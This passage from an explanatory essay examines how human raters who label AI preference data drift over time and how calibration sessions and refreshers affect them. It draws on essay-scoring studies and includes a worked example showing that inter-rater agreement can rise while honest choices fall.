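Telling raters "Don't be fooled by confident answers" could have the same effect. They might start marking down justified confidence, much as OpenAI's request for humility may have taught its labelers to reward hedges. Frame-of-reference training avoids this by showing people what deserves each verdict. It resembles the practice with feedback that changed people's choices in the delivery game. A calibration session for honesty should therefore spend as much time on confident answers that deserve to win as on those that don't.

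### How raters drift

Raters who pass a calibration test may still be subject to rater drift, a gradual change in how they apply the same standard. A rater who has learned to value disclosed failures could slip back into favoring polished responses, or become so alert to omissions that they start to reward any admission at all.

Congdon and McQueen (2000) measured changes of this kind in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*. Sixteen trained raters scored writing by 8,285 schoolchildren over seven rating days, then rescored the first day's work. Ten of the 16 were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first.

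Raters don't always drift in the same direction. *Rater Effects on Essay Scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011), a study of a national writing test for 14-year-olds in England, found no significant overall trend toward harsher or more lenient marking, but individual raters' severity was unstable over time. In a preference dataset, such changes could cancel out in the average while still adding noise to the labels. They would matter more if a few people supplied most of the data, as happened at one stage of Anthropic's project.

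This makes drift hard to catch with occasional test pairs. Suppose each rater judges 200 pairs a week, including ten with known answers. By the usual power calculation, detecting a fall in one rater's accuracy from 85% to 75% would take about 250 test pairs from before the fall and 250 from after it. At ten a week, each set would take 25 weeks. With 100 raters, however, the developer collects 1,000 results a week, so it can detect that the whole group has declined and needs a refresher much sooner than it can tell which individual raters need one.

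### Do breaks and refreshers matter?

The Educational Testing Service, which developed the TOEFL and GRE exams, requires raters to score a calibration set before they begin a scoring session. In *Applying Cognitive Theory to the Human Essay Rating Process* (2020), its researchers Finn, Arslan and Walsh examined whether raters forget the standard between sessions. The more days had passed since a rater's last session, the less accurate they were on both the calibration set and the pre-scored essays mixed in with real ones.

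The second result suggests that the calibration set didn't fully undo the effect of the break, because raters had already completed it when they scored those essays. But raters weren't randomly assigned to longer or shorter breaks, and those who work less often may also have less practice or less interest in the job. The study also doesn't compare raters who had a refresher with similar raters who didn't, so we can't tell how much accuracy the calibration set restored.

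Developers could schedule refreshers after breaks as well as at fixed intervals. Someone who labels every day gets constant practice, but may be reinforcing a bad habit if nobody corrects their mistakes. A rater returning after a month is more likely to have forgotten details, such as when an exception to the honesty rule applies.

Calibration may also be better at making each rater consistent than at making raters agree. Weigle (1998) studied eight new and eight experienced essay raters in *Using FACETS to Model Rater Training Effects*. Before training, the new raters tended to be harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training made most raters more consistent and narrowed the difference between the groups, but some raters remained significantly harsher than others.

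If honesty calibration works the same way, some raters will apply the rule more strictly than others even after several sessions. Consistent differences are easier to handle than erratic ones, because a developer can estimate how strict each rater is and adjust for it. But this adjustment can't correct the labels of a rater who consistently prefers empty hedges.

The essay evidence doesn't show whether refreshers improve preference labels. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's paper on its early assistant reports labels from the same raters before and after a recalibration. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret on its own, because raters gain experience between the two measurements, careless raters may leave, and the models usually improve, which changes the answers being compared. Giving the refresher to a random half of the raters first would solve this if both halves judged the same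 pairs.

### When there is no agreed answer

An exam board can decide what counts as a four-point essay, publish examples, and treat that decision as the correct score. In preference labeling, developers can do the same for some pairs, such as two reports on the same billing job when everyone can see the test log. For many others, such as two ways of comforting someone after a breakup, reasonable experts will disagree. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with their raters, and nothing suggests that the raters were wrong every time.

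Forcing a verdict on such pairs would teach raters to imitate the person who wrote the answer key, and could hide a disagreement about what the rule means. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can give very consistent ratings while measuring something other than what the developer intended. Repeating the same pairs won't reveal this, because the rater will give the same answers. Discussing the pairs can reveal it, if raters have to explain their choices and don't simply learn which answer was "correct".

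Raters can agree more often while making the honest choice less often. Consider an invented set of pairs in which one answer hedges, with the hedge warranted in half the pairs and empty in the other half. Before calibration, each rater makes the honest choice 60% of the time on both kinds, so two raters agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pairs. After a poorly designed session, they pick the hedged answer 90% of the time. They then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, but make the honest choice on 90% of the warranted pairs and only 10% of the empty ones. Their overall rate of honest choices falls from 60% to 50%.

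A developer who tracked only agreement would consider this session a great success. Measuring accuracy separately on warranted and empty hedges would reveal the problem, as long as experts had chosen the correct labels based on evidence and not on their own taste for cautious prose. If the evidence doesn't show which answer in a pair is more honest, the pair doesn't belong in the test raters have to pass. Raters can still label it, and their disagreement may be the most accurate record of what people prefer.
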